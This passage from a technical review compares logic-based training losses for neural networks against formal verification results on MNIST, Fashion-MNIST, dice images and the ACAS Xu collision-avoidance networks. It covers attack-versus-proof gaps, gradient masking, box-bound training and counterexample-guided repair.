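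The results are different for classification robustness. At half the radius, the proved share on Fashion-MNIST is 56.0% for QLL, 6.2% for DL2 and 4.4% for STL. On MNIST, it is 88.2% for QLL and 38.6% for DL2. DL2's standard deviation on MNIST is 41 points, which again suggests that a few networks did well and the others failed.

### The missing adversarial-training baseline

None of these experiments shows how much of the gain comes from the logic, because the baselines trained without the difficult inputs that PGD found. This is less of a problem when comparing logics with each other, because they all used PGD with the same settings. But each search followed its own logic's loss, so a logic with a flat loss also had a worse search.

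Ordinary adversarial training would be a strong alternative for nearly every property in the paper, because all but the threshold property follow from correct prediction. If a network labels a clothing image correctly throughout the box, the true class outscores every other class, including all footwear. Likewise, a network that identifies all three visible faces correctly throughout the box never predicts two opposite faces and always predicts one from each opposite pair.

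The paper's figures hint at how adversarial training would do. The Fashion-MNIST networks trained with QLL for classification robustness used a loss very close to that of adversarial training. For these networks, Marabou proved classification robustness at radius 0.1 for 56.0% of the images. The clothing and footwear property must also hold for those images, although the networks were not trained for it. At the same radius, networks trained directly for that property had proofs for only 31.0% of the images with DL2 and at most 28.4% with STL.

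So adversarial training would probably have beaten DL2 and STL on the proved share of a property written for them. The comparison is inexact because the networks with 56.0% were trained at twice the radius and were about 7 points less accurate, and the true share for DL2 could be as high as 67.6%. It also doesn't show that adversarial training would match QLL's 87% to 97%. QLL may have a real advantage on this property, where its loss doesn't penalize confusion within a group and concentrates on confusion between groups.

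The paper reports p = 1 for clothing and footwear and for "not both", but only p = 5 for classification robustness. At p = 1, QLL's loss for classification robustness is exactly the cross-entropy of adversarial training, so changing this one constant would show whether QLL improves on adversarial training. If p = 1 did as well as p = 5, the 46.0% would be a result about adversarial training, and the failures of DL2, STL and the fuzzy logics would mean that they do worse than a standard method that needs no logic.

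### How fair the comparison is

Flinkow and colleagues used the same rule to weight the logic loss for every logic, rescaling it at each step so that its gradient was half as long as that of the prediction loss. No one tuned the weight in QLL's favor, but the rule still affects the logics differently. DL2's loss acts only on images where the search has found a violation, while a signed loss acts on all of them. As violations become rare, the rule concentrates DL2's entire gradient on a few images. A different weight might suit DL2 better, and the group's earlier trouble with loss weights suggests that this could matter in practice. A fairer test would choose the weight for each logic on separate validation images and then verify once on the test images.

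The group that proposed QLL also designed and ran its evaluation, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. This matters most for the dice property, because the group had been reporting verification results on it since the poster, while still developing the logic. The final dice figures are therefore not a fresh test. The direction of any bias on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is harder to judge. The paper reports both weak and strong results for QLL, and it includes the undecided shares so readers can check them.

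Flinkow and colleagues kept the networks tiny so that Marabou could finish, and they call the experiments purely demonstrative because of the size of the models and datasets. In a larger network, more ReLUs would be unstable and more cases would time out. Marabou already left 30% to 37% of QLL's classification robustness cases undecided, so QLL's proved share could then fall sharply even if the property held just as often.

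The code for both papers is public, so another group could rerun the comparison with an adversarially trained network and a faster verifier. Most verifiers also support classification robustness, the property on which QLL's lead is hardest to interpret.

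## Why surviving attacks does not mean being proved

The experiments that compare the logics also show that withstanding an attack can be a poor predictor of being proved robust. In the 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues, MNIST networks trained with Gödel's logic withstood an attack for 94.7% of the images, yet Marabou proved classification robustness for none. Networks trained with QLL on the clothing and footwear property withstood the attack for 99.0% of the images, and Marabou proved the property for 87.2%.

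Four things can open such a gap:

- The attack has a gradient to follow but still misses a counterexample.
- The loss gives the attack no gradient.
- The network satisfies the property around its training images but not around new ones.
- The property holds, but the verifier runs out of time.

The loss that guides the attack usually accounts for at least half of the gap with DL2 and the fuzzy logics, but it accounts for almost none of the gap with QLL.

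### A violation between the sampled points

A network with one input and three ReLUs is enough to show how an attack fails:

$$f(x)=1.2-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.3-x)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-0.3)$$

The property requires f(x) to stay at or below 1 for every x between −1 and 1. It fails between 0.2 and 0.4, where the output peaks at 1.2. A check at five evenly spaced inputs misses this violation.

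| x | f(x) | DL2 loss | Slope of DL2 loss | Signed loss, f(x) − 1 | Slope of signed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −2 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −2 |

With DL2, the slope is zero at every input that satisfies the property, so PGD doesn't move if it starts at one of these inputs. It finds the violation only if a random start lands between 0.2 and 0.4, which happens one time in ten. Three random starts all miss 73% of the time. The logic loss at inputs that satisfy the property also has no effect on the weights, so training would leave the violation in place.

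The signed loss, which STL and QLL use for a single comparison, gives the search a direction. Starting from 0 with steps of 0.1, PGD reaches the peak in three steps. But from −0.5, or any other start below −0.3, it follows the slope left to the edge of the region, where the output is only 0.7, and gets stuck. The probability that three random starts all miss is about 4%, which is much lower than 73% but not zero.

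The step size also matters. With steps of 0.5, a search that starts at 0 jumps over the peak to 0.5, then follows the slope back to 0, and repeats this forever.

A complete verifier avoids this problem. The output is a straight line between the points where a ReLU switches on or off, so the verifier only has to check the ends of three straight pieces, and the peak is one of those ends.

Images make the search much harder. If a violation required just ten pixels to each fall within a particular tenth of their range, a random start would land in it on average once in ten billion tries.

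### Training against a lower bound

PGD gives only a lower bound on the highest loss in the region. In the example, the highest signed loss at the five points is −0.2, and the true maximum is 0.2. More steps and more starts can raise the lower bound but can't turn it into an upper bound. (The 2024 paper by Flinkow and colleagues calls this quantity an upper bound in one passage and a lower bound in another. For PGD, the second is right.)

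Training then reduces the lower bound, either by removing the violation or by changing the network so that the search no longer reaches it. The training loss falls in both cases.

Attacks can miss many counterexamples. In the 2024 experiment on the MNIST threshold property, the attack found none on the DL2 network at radius 0.4, even with twice as many steps as in training, while Marabou found counterexamples for 283 of 500 images.

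### Two attacks on the same networks

In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues attacked each trained network in two ways. The "own attack" searches for inputs that give a high value of the loss the network was trained with. The "common attack" does the same with QLL's loss for every network. The table gives the results, in percent, for classification robustness on MNIST at radius 0.2. The second column is the share of randomly drawn inputs that meet the condition. The last column is the share proved at half the radius, with the undecided share in brackets.

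| Training | Random inputs | Own attack | Common attack | Proved | Undecided | Proved at half radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 (13.8) |
| DL2 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 38.6 (12.2) |
| Gödel | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 (15.8) |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 (13.2) |
| Product | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 (12.0) |
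| Yager | 94.8 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 (4.8) |
| STL | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 (23.4) |
| QLL | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 | 88.2 (0.8) |

The fuzzy logics' own attacks did barely better than random sampling. Gödel's attack failed on 94.7% of the images, and random inputs met the condition 95.3% of the time. This would happen if the flat loss kept the search at its starting points. The search during training had the same problem, so it rarely gave these networks violations to learn from.

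STL is harder to explain, because its loss isn't flat when the property holds. The gradient of its "and" sometimes has the wrong sign. Suppose the true class leads one rival by 0.5 and another by 0.65. With ν = 5, increasing the second lead slightly lowers the overall value, so an attack trying to lower that value pushes the second rival further behind. But the slope here is only about −0.04, so this may not account for a 60-point difference between the two attacks.

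The dice photographs come close to a controlled test of the attack's effect. On "not both", training with Gödel's and Łukasiewicz's logics probably reproduced the baseline networks. Gödel's attack found no counterexample for 95.0% of the photographs, and Łukasiewicz's found none for 97.4%. The common attack found none for 55.3% in both cases. If the weights are the same, the difference of about 40 points comes entirely from the attack.

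The next table covers the other properties. STL and QLL share a row on the threshold property because their losses are identical there.

| Property | Training | Own attack | Common attack | Proved | Undecided | Proved at half radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, MNIST | DL2 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 95.6 (3.0) |
| Threshold, MNIST | STL, QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 100.0 (0.0) |
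| Threshold, Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 100.0 | 39.4 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 85.0 (6.2) |
| Threshold, Fashion-MNIST | STL, QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 100.0 (0.0) |
| Clothing and footwear | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 | 85.6 (8.8) |
| Clothing and footwear | STL | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 | 79.2 (14.6) |
| Clothing and footwear | QLL | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 | 99.8 (0.0) |
| Not both, dice | DL2 | 95.9 | 65.0 | 13.5 | 4.4 | 44.4 (2.1) |
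| Not both, dice | STL | 97.1 | 97.4 | 73.5 | 0.9 | 90.0 (0.3) |
| Not both, dice | QLL | 95.6 | 95.3 | 69.7 | 2.4 | 88.8 (0.9) |
| Exactly one, dice | DL2 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 25.3 (2.1) |
| Exactly one, dice | STL | 41.8 | 44.7 | 10.6 | 4.4 | 34.7 (1.8) |
| Exactly one, dice | QLL | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 5.9 | 42.4 (1.8) |

Survival rates under each logic's own attack are useless for comparing logics. On MNIST classification robustness, QLL's networks have the lowest such rate but the highest proved share. When every network faces the same attack, the survival rates rank the logics in about the same order as the proofs do.

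The common attack isn't neutral, however, because only the QLL networks were trained against it. An attack that uses none of the logics' losses would be fairer, and a counterexample found by any attack should count against a network. On "exactly one", STL's own attack was slightly stronger than the common one.

### Gradient masking and AutoPGD

Researchers studying adversarial attacks encountered this problem years earlier and named it gradient masking. A network can look robust because an attack gets no useful gradient from it, even though counterexamples are nearby. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences, found that seven relied on a form of masking, and broke six of those completely. Soon afterwards, Mosbach and colleagues found that some methods that regularise a network's raw scores mainly made the attacker's search harder.

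In those cases, the problem came from the network or the defence around it, whereas with DL2 and the fuzzy logics, part of it comes from the loss the attack uses. That part is easier to fix because an evaluator can switch to another loss without changing the network, though any masking by the network itself may remain.

Croce and Hein introduced AutoPGD in 2020 to make attacks less dependent on a well-chosen step size. It starts with large steps and adds momentum. When progress stalls, it halves the step and returns to the best input found so far. In the one-input example, the search that jumps between 0 and 0.5 would return to 0.5, halve its step and land on 0.25, where the output is 1.1.

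Both Flinkow papers use AutoPGD, so a badly chosen fixed step size doesn't explain their gaps. But it can't help where the loss is flat, because a zero gradient gives no direction at any step size.

More recent evidence suggests that the choice of search algorithm matters fairly little for networks that already give useful gradients. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that AutoPGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes does worse. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, ordinary PGD typically came within one percentage point of a much slower ensemble of attacks. The comparison with the logic experiments is loose, because these networks were far larger and adversarially trained. Still, changing the loss moved some MNIST results by more than 90 points. Even when several attacks give similar results, they may all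 have missed the same counterexamples.

### How much each cause contributes

The two attack columns make it possible to split the gap between the own attack and the proofs:

$$\text{own}-\text{proved}=(\text{own}-\text{common})+(\text{common}-\text{true})+(\text{true}-\text{proved})$$

The terms on the right measure, in order, the effect of the attack's loss, the counterexamples that the common attack missed, and the cases where the property holds but was not proved. The share of cases where the property actually holds is at least the proved share. It is no higher than the share that survives the common attack, or than the proved and undecided shares combined. These limits give a range, in percentage points, for each of the last two terms.

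| Networks | Whole gap | Attack's loss | Missed by common attack | True but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, classification, MNIST | 94.7 | 94.4 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| DL2, classification, MNIST | 60.0 | 47.3 | 0 to 12.7 | 0 to 12.7 |
| QLL, classification, MNIST | 21.7 | about 0 | 0 to 21.8 | 0 to 21.8 |
| DL2, threshold, MNIST | 75.8 | 37.3 | 9.3 to 38.5 | 0 to 29.2 |
| DL2, clothing and footwear | 68.8 | 38.0 | 0 to 30.8 | 0 to 30.8 |
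| QLL, clothing and footwear | 11.8 | 0 | 0 to 11.8 | 0 to 11.8 |
| QLL, not both, dice | 25.9 | 0.3 | 23.2 to 25.6 | 0 to 2.4 |
| QLL, exactly one, dice | 36.8 | 1.8 | 29.1 to 35.0 | 0 to 5.9 |

The split is approximate, because the attacked and verified images differ on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and the results varied widely between training runs.

Time-outs probably explain much of QLL's gap between surviving attacks and being proved on clothing and footwear. Marabou refuted the property for only 0.8% of the images and left 12.0% undecided, so nearly all the images that survived the attack but were not proved were undecided.

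For DL2 on MNIST classification robustness, the proved and undecided shares add up to 36.8%, but only 23.1% of the images survived the common attack. If the images given to the verifier are typical, the property is false for about half of the undecided ones. Running the attack on those images would show which ones.

The dice results are more worrying for anyone who relies on attacks. On "not both", Marabou found counterexamples for 27.9% of the photographs on the QLL networks, while the common attack found them for 4.7%. On the baseline networks, Marabou found them for 56.2% at half the radius, while the attack found them for 43.5% at the full radius. The smaller box lies inside the larger one, so the attack missed counterexamples in the region it searched. The form of the property may explain the misses. The property fails if both faces in any of three opposite pairs score high, and a search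 that targets the pair nearest to failing may neglect a pair it could have pushed further. A mismatch between the attacked and verified regions would produce a similar pattern. Flinkow and colleagues could rule this out by running Marabou's counterexamples through the attack's test.

### From training images to new ones

The tables don't show this cause, because both Flinkow papers report attacks and verification on test images only. It matters to a developer who sees the logic loss fall on the training images and expects verification to succeed around new images.

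Evidence from ordinary adversarial training is encouraging. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) measured each image's critical radius, the size up to which no change to the image alters the network's classification. In most cases, adversarial training significantly increased these radii for both training and test images. It is not known whether the same holds for properties other than robustness when a network is trained with a logic loss. For a given network, this could be tested by trying to prove the property around equal numbers of training and test images and comparing the success rates.

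Even a perfect result on test images leaves some uncertainty about new ones. If a verifier proves a property for all of 500 randomly chosen images, then with 95% confidence it would succeed for at least 99.4% of images from the same source. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) develops a more general guarantee. Its method checks local robustness at a large enough sample of points and derives a statement about the whole network that holds with high probability. The local checks can be proofs or attacks. If they are attacks, the guarantee covers only resistance to the attack used, which may have missed counterexamples.

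### Predicting proofs from attacks

Recent work has found limits on the share of inputs that can be proved robust, and some patterns in it, but no reliable formula for it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) bounds robust accuracy from above with a strong attack and from below with an incomplete verifier, so the width of the range depends on both tools. Networks trained against PGD can do badly under an incomplete verifier and well under a complete one, so a low proved share may be due more to the verifier than to the network.

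*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares computed robustness guarantees with the results of attacks on networks that label every pixel of a photograph. For each image, it keeps the most damaging of three attacks. The gap between guarantee and attack seems to grow considerably with the radius, partly because the guarantees are tight only for small changes and partly because attacks overestimate robustness.

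*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares two MNIST classifiers on digits slanted by a generative model. Their accuracy on these digits was almost the same, at 78.7% and 79.5%. Their certified robustness was also nearly equal at the smaller of two radii, at 91.4% and 91.0%. At the larger radius, it was 37.0% for the first network and 73.8% for the second, which was trained against PGD attacks. The accuracy figures come from generated digits rather than worst cases, so they are closer to random sampling than to an attack, but anyone using them to choose between the networks would still have been misled.

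The logic experiments suggest, as a rough rule, attacking at twice the radius that needs a proof. For the image classifiers in the tables above, the proved share at half the radius was never more than 7 points below the share that survived the common attack at the full radius, and it was often well above. On the dice, the rule failed by up to 21 points. The rule can save verification time during development, but only the verifier can confirm the result.

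### The missing bound

Flinkow and colleagues list as a limitation of their 2026 paper that they have no theorem guaranteeing that a given share of proofs would succeed if the logic loss on test data were low enough. Such a theorem would be very useful, because evaluating a loss takes far less computation than verification. In their experiments, training took a little under four days of computing time and verification took almost nine.

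Capucci and colleagues establish part of the link between loss and proof. They prove that a QLL loss L at an input x corresponds to a degree of satisfaction e^(−L), which equals the degree to which their logic can prove the condition at x. Every loss value therefore has a logical meaning, not just zero. But the theorem covers only one input at a time. In the one-input example, the degree is above 1, which counts as satisfied, at all five sampled points, but it is 0.82 at the peak between them.

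To get from one input to the whole region, one needs to know how fast the loss can change. If changing every input value by at most r changes the loss by at most K·r, then

$$\max_{x\in B_\varepsilon(x_0)} L(x)\;\le\; L(x_0)+K\varepsilon$$

and a right-hand side of zero or less proves the property for QLL whenever the condition uses only "and". In the example, K is 2, the radius is 1 and the signed loss at the centre is −0.4, so the bound is 1.6. The true maximum is 0.2. Splitting the region into smaller boxes tightens the bound, but in hundreds of dimensions the number of boxes explodes. A tighter K over each box would help, and computing one is a verification problem in its own right. Certified training keeps such a bound low from the start.

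Capucci and colleagues plan to add a soft "for all" to their logic, written as an integral over the region. A soft version may not be enough for a guarantee. One natural choice is (1/p) log of the average of e^(pL), which approaches the true maximum of L as p grows. In the one-input example, this is about −0.25 at p = 5, so the property would count as satisfied despite the violation. The value becomes positive only when p reaches about 18. Capucci and colleagues also want to allow hard versions alongside soft ones, but a hard "for all" is the exact maximum over the region, and PGD can only give a lower bound on it.

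## Collision-avoidance and drone controllers

A verifier can split the input region of a controller with five or six inputs into pieces small enough to bound, but this is infeasible for the box around an image, which has hundreds of dimensions. Controllers are harder to verify in another way, because their properties are mostly global and a controller that behaves correctly in 99.9% of the input region still fails.

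### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table of over two gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers compressed the table into 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are a distance, two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

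Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tried to prove them with Reluplex, the predecessor of Marabou. The figures in the table are numbers of networks. Properties 7 to 10 each apply to a network with a particular previous advisory and vertical separation, and the table includes these two values only where they matter.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Held | Failed | Timed out |
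|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | 0 | 0 |
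| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" is best | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" is best | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn is best | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" is best | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" is best | 1 | 0 | 0 |
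| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" is best | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The property held for 130 of the 171 pairs of network and property (76%), although the developers had trained the networks only to match the lookup table. Property 2 accounts for 35 of the 36 failures. Without it, the property held for 129 of 135 pairs, failed for one and timed out for five. That one failure, on property 8, confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations. A logic loss therefore has much less room to help here than on image classifiers, where almost nothing may be provable after ordinary training.

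The proofs were slow even though the networks have only five inputs, because a large input box leaves many ReLUs unstable. Proving property 1 took an average of 2 hours 40 minutes for each network on which it held, and proving property 6 took 50 hours for its single network.

### Property 2 as a training loss

Property 2 constrains three of the five inputs. The outer bounds of its input region depend on the range of the whole input space. The table uses the range from property 7 because that property appears to cover every input's full range.

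| Input | Property 2 | Whole input space |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Angle to intruder (radians) | −π to π | −π to π |
| Intruder's heading (radians) | −π to π | −π to π |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 1,145 to 1,200 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 to 60 | 0 to 1,200 |

The lowest score marks the best advisory, so "clear of conflict" (COC) is not the worst if at least one of the four turns scores higher. With W and S for weak and strong, and L and R for left and right, the condition is

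$$y_{\mathrm{COC}}<y_{\mathrm{WL}}\;\lor\;y_{\mathrm{COC}}<y_{\mathrm{WR}}\;\lor\;y_{\mathrm{COC}}<y_{\mathrm{SL}}\;\lor\;y_{\mathrm{COC}}<y_{\mathrm{SR}}$$

Ignoring ties, DL2's loss is the product of the four shortfalls:

$$L=\prod_{a\,\in\,\{\mathrm{WL},\,\mathrm{WR},\,\mathrm{SL},\,\mathrm{SR}\}}\max(y_{\mathrm{COC}}-y_a,\;0)$$

Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 5 and the turns score 4.9, 3, 2 and 1. The loss is 0.1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 2.4. It falls at a rate of 24 as the 4.9 score rises, but at only 0.6 to 1.2 as any of the other turns' scores rises, so training mainly pushes up the turn closest to overtaking "clear of conflict". This repair doesn't need to change which advisory is best, because the best advisory is the one with the lowest score.

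A product of four terms can also become very small while the property still fails. If all four turns score 4.9, the loss is 0.0001 and each slope is 0.001, which provides almost no training signal. The product also depends heavily on the units, since doubling every score multiplies the loss by 16. If the loss is instead the smallest of the four shortfalls, it is 0.1 in both examples and only doubles when the scores double.

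At every training step, PGD has to search the same box, wherever the data points are. It also needs step sizes suited to each input's units, because the box spans about 4,800 feet in one dimension and 6.3 radians in another.

Copying the bounds by hand can introduce errors. In the 2025 paper by Flinkow and colleagues, the worked example of property 2 lists 60 feet per second as a lower bound on the intruder's speed, when it should be an upper bound. A program with that lower bound would search speeds from 60 to 1,200 feet per second and overlap the intended region only at 60.

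### Training without the original data

The developers of ACAS Xu have not released its training data. Jia and Rinard asked for the data, but the developers declined for regulatory reasons and suggested HorizontalCAS, their open-source system for generating similar lookup tables (*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, 2021).

HorizontalCAS is an imperfect substitute. It fixes both aircraft's speeds, so its networks have only three inputs. Jia and Rinard modified it to vary the speeds, but only between 50 and 200. Property 2 concerns an aircraft flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, so the inputs it covers lie entirely outside the table. They tested property 9 instead because it fitted best.

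The original networks are public, however, so researchers can also draw random inputs and label them with the networks' advisories. These samples cover the full input space, but their labels reproduce any mistakes in the networks. The samples also include very few points where they matter most. Property 2's box fills about one five-thousandth of the input space, so a uniform sample of 10,000 inputs would include about two from it. Accuracy on such a sample is therefore almost no evidence of how the network behaves inside the box.

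### Checking every input on a grid

When a controller has so few inputs, rounding them makes an exhaustive check possible. Jia and Rinard added a step before the network that rounds each input to the nearest value in the lookup table. With 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and four values for each of the two speeds, the network can receive only 860,672 different inputs. Running a small network on all of them took 0.4 seconds, and running a larger one took 0.9 seconds.

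Property 9 covers 60 of these inputs, and checking them took 0.002 seconds on either network. The verifier ReluVal took 0.6 seconds to analyse the property on the small network without rounding and 171 seconds on the larger one. Checking individual inputs also avoids the rounding errors that can make a verifier's answer wrong, provided the check runs on the same software as the aircraft.

The proof applies to the network together with its rounding step. The original network could still violate the property between grid points. Rounding also makes the advisory change abruptly between grid cells, though Jia and Rinard point to earlier simulations in which this kind of rounding gave effective collision avoidance. The method is infeasible for images, because even 784 black-or-white pixels would give about 10²³⁶ inputs to check.

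### Computing the loss on boxes

In *ART*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained ACAS Xu networks with a loss that covers whole boxes of inputs. For each box, their program computes bounds that contain every output the network can produce there. The loss is the largest distance by which any output within these bounds violates the property. A loss of zero therefore proves the property without a separate verifier. When conditions are combined, "and" takes the larger violation and "or" the smaller, as in Gödel's logic.

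Loose bounds produce apparent violations that no real input causes. In a small example by Lin and colleagues, a network takes an object's speed (0 to 5) and angle (0.5 to 2.5), and must score "report" above "ignore". Bounds computed from these ranges put "report" at no less than −4.25 and "ignore" at no more than 7.625, so "ignore" might lead by as much as 11.875. Its true largest lead is 6.375, at speed 5 and angle 0.5. Splitting both input ranges in half gives four smaller boxes, and the largest lead computed for any of them is 9.125. This reduces the overestimate without changing the network's weights, but training is still needed to remove the real violation. Alternating between splitting and training gave a proof after 11 rounds, with 76 boxes.

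For ACAS Xu, they used tighter bounds and split up to 200 of the highest-loss boxes at a time. The program chooses which input to halve a box along by multiplying the box's width along each input by an estimate of how strongly that input affects the loss. They started with the public networks where available, and trained on both the properties and 10,000 random inputs labelled by these networks. The table gives the share of networks proved to satisfy all their properties. Accuracy is the share of 5,000 other random inputs on which the trained network gives the same advisory as the original.

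| Original networks | Splitting | Proved (%) | Mean accuracy (%) | Lowest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | Yes | 100 | 96.10 | 90.38 |
| 36 unsafe | No | 94.44 | 94.45 | 87.88 |
| 9 safe | Yes | 100 | 96.25 | 93.82 |
| 9 safe | No | 88.89 | 94.29 | 86.32 |

Training on bounds without splitting succeeded for 34 of the 36 unsafe networks and 8 of the 9 safe ones. Adding splitting made it succeed for the other three and raised accuracy by about two points.

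At least 35 of the 36 "unsafe" networks violate property 2. Katz and colleagues judged those violations acceptable, so ART mostly repaired a fault that may not have mattered in flight.

Networks that were already safe lost 3.75 points of accuracy on average, nearly as much as the 3.90 lost by the unsafe ones, so fixing violations doesn't seem to explain the loss. Most of it probably comes from retraining on a small sample, or from having to satisfy bounds stricter than the property itself.

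In a second test, a network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and 500 properties require its predictions to stay stable around particular inputs. A network from earlier work satisfied 328 of these properties and had 99.9% accuracy. Using ART, Lin and colleagues proved 481 on a network of a different size, which had 96.8% accuracy. Without splitting, they proved 420, and accuracy was 86.3%. The loss never reached zero, so the method doesn't always end in a complete proof.

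### The nearest test of a logic loss on ACAS Xu

Lin and colleagues also computed their loss at individual inputs, which is close to training with a logic loss. They chose eight networks that together cover all ten properties. In one version, they trained on 5,000 points sampled from the properties' regions, and in the other on counterexamples that ReluVal had found. Both versions kept the original training points to preserve accuracy.

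In most cases, neither version produced networks that satisfied the properties, and accuracy sometimes fell sharply. The researchers stopped training on counterexamples after 20 passes because they saw no further improvement. In the same paper, they proved the properties for every network trained with a loss computed on boxes, which is good evidence that the loss's coverage mattered more than its formulas.

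This is weaker evidence against DL2 or the fuzzy logics, because neither version used PGD to look for the worst inputs as the weights changed, and taking the smaller violation for "or" gives different gradients from DL2's product. Flinkow and colleagues didn't fill this gap in 2025. They used a drone controller instead, saying that the ACAS Xu data are not public. Their reason is understandable but not decisive, since labels from the public networks were enough for ART. One direct test would be to train the same networks with DL2 and PGD on the same samples, then run Marabou on all 171 pairs of network and property.

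### Correcting the output instead of training

An added layer can also make a network satisfy a property by changing its output. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, add a final layer that checks whether the input lies in a property's region. If it does and the scores violate the property, the layer rearranges them so the property holds, keeping the same best advisory whenever the property allows.

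Leino and colleagues reverse the usual convention, so the highest score is best. For example, suppose "clear of conflict" scores 100 and the turns score 900, 300, 140 and 500. "Clear of conflict" is then worst, which violates property 2. Their layer can change the scores, in the same order, to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, so that "clear of conflict" is no longer worst and the turn with 900 is still best.

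The extra layer guarantees the properties for any network weights, as long as the properties don't contradict each other. Without retraining, it made all 45 networks safe on the nine properties that concern only the order of the scores. It never changed the best advisory on the samples from ART, so accuracy stayed at 100%. The layer took about a quarter of a millisecond per input.

With splitting, every network trained with ART had a proof, and accuracy fell by about four points. Leino and colleagues report a loss of nearly six points, which seems too high because their accuracy figures for ART, 94.4% and 94.3%, match the results without splitting, where some networks had no proof.

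The layer can also make scores jump when an intruder crosses the edge of a property's region (55,947.691 feet away for property 2), a drawback this comparison doesn't measure. These jumps could matter because ACAS Xu doesn't know the aircraft's exact positions. As Leino and colleagues explain, it averages the scores over the possible positions, weighted by probability, before choosing an advisory. Swapping a score of 100 for one of 300 can therefore change the final choice even when the best advisory at each position stays the same. The averaging also weakens their argument for leaving out property 1, which is that exact score values often mean little.

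Training with the layer in place gave no clear advantage. The method is a strong alternative to a logic loss when the aim is to guarantee the property for the complete controller, but it doesn't show that the network itself has learned the property.

### Repairing a network with counterexamples

Training can also use a verifier. Counterexample-guided repair uses one to search for an input that violates the property, then retrains the network to satisfy the property at every counterexample found so far. It repeats these steps until the verifier finds no more counterexamples. If the process terminates, the verifier has proved the property, whereas training with PGD gives no proof. Repair also treats the property at each counterexample as a constraint, while a logic loss only adds a penalty that training can trade off against accuracy.

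Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied whether the repair process must end. A model simpler than theirs shows how it can go on forever. Suppose a model outputs θ − x, where θ is its only weight, and the output must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1. The property holds only if θ is at least 1. If θ starts at 0, the verifier might return the counterexample x = 0.5, and the smallest repair sets θ to 0.5. The verifier might then return 0.75, then 0.875, and so on without end. If the verifier always returns the worst counterexample, it returns x = 1 first, and one repair is enough.

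Boetius and colleagues proved that repair with the worst counterexamples ends for linear models and single ReLUs. They also showed that it may never end when the counterexamples are arbitrary, or when a ReLU network must satisfy a property over an unbounded region. They left open whether it ends for a ReLU network over a bounded box, which is the case that matters for ACAS Xu.

In practice, arbitrary counterexamples worked well. On ACAS Xu networks, repair was consistently faster with a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample than with one that searched for the worst. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of rounds, but finding them usually took more time than the fewer rounds saved. Arbitrary counterexamples may work well because retraining tends to overshoot. In the example above, raising θ slightly beyond what each counterexample requires ends the process after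 a limited number of rounds.

These results suggest that using counterexamples can work, even though training on them was unsuccessful in the ART paper. Finding new counterexamples after each repair, and enforcing the property at all of them, may make the difference. The two papers used different methods to change the weights, so comparing them doesn't show which of these matters more.

### How far from its path a drone can be

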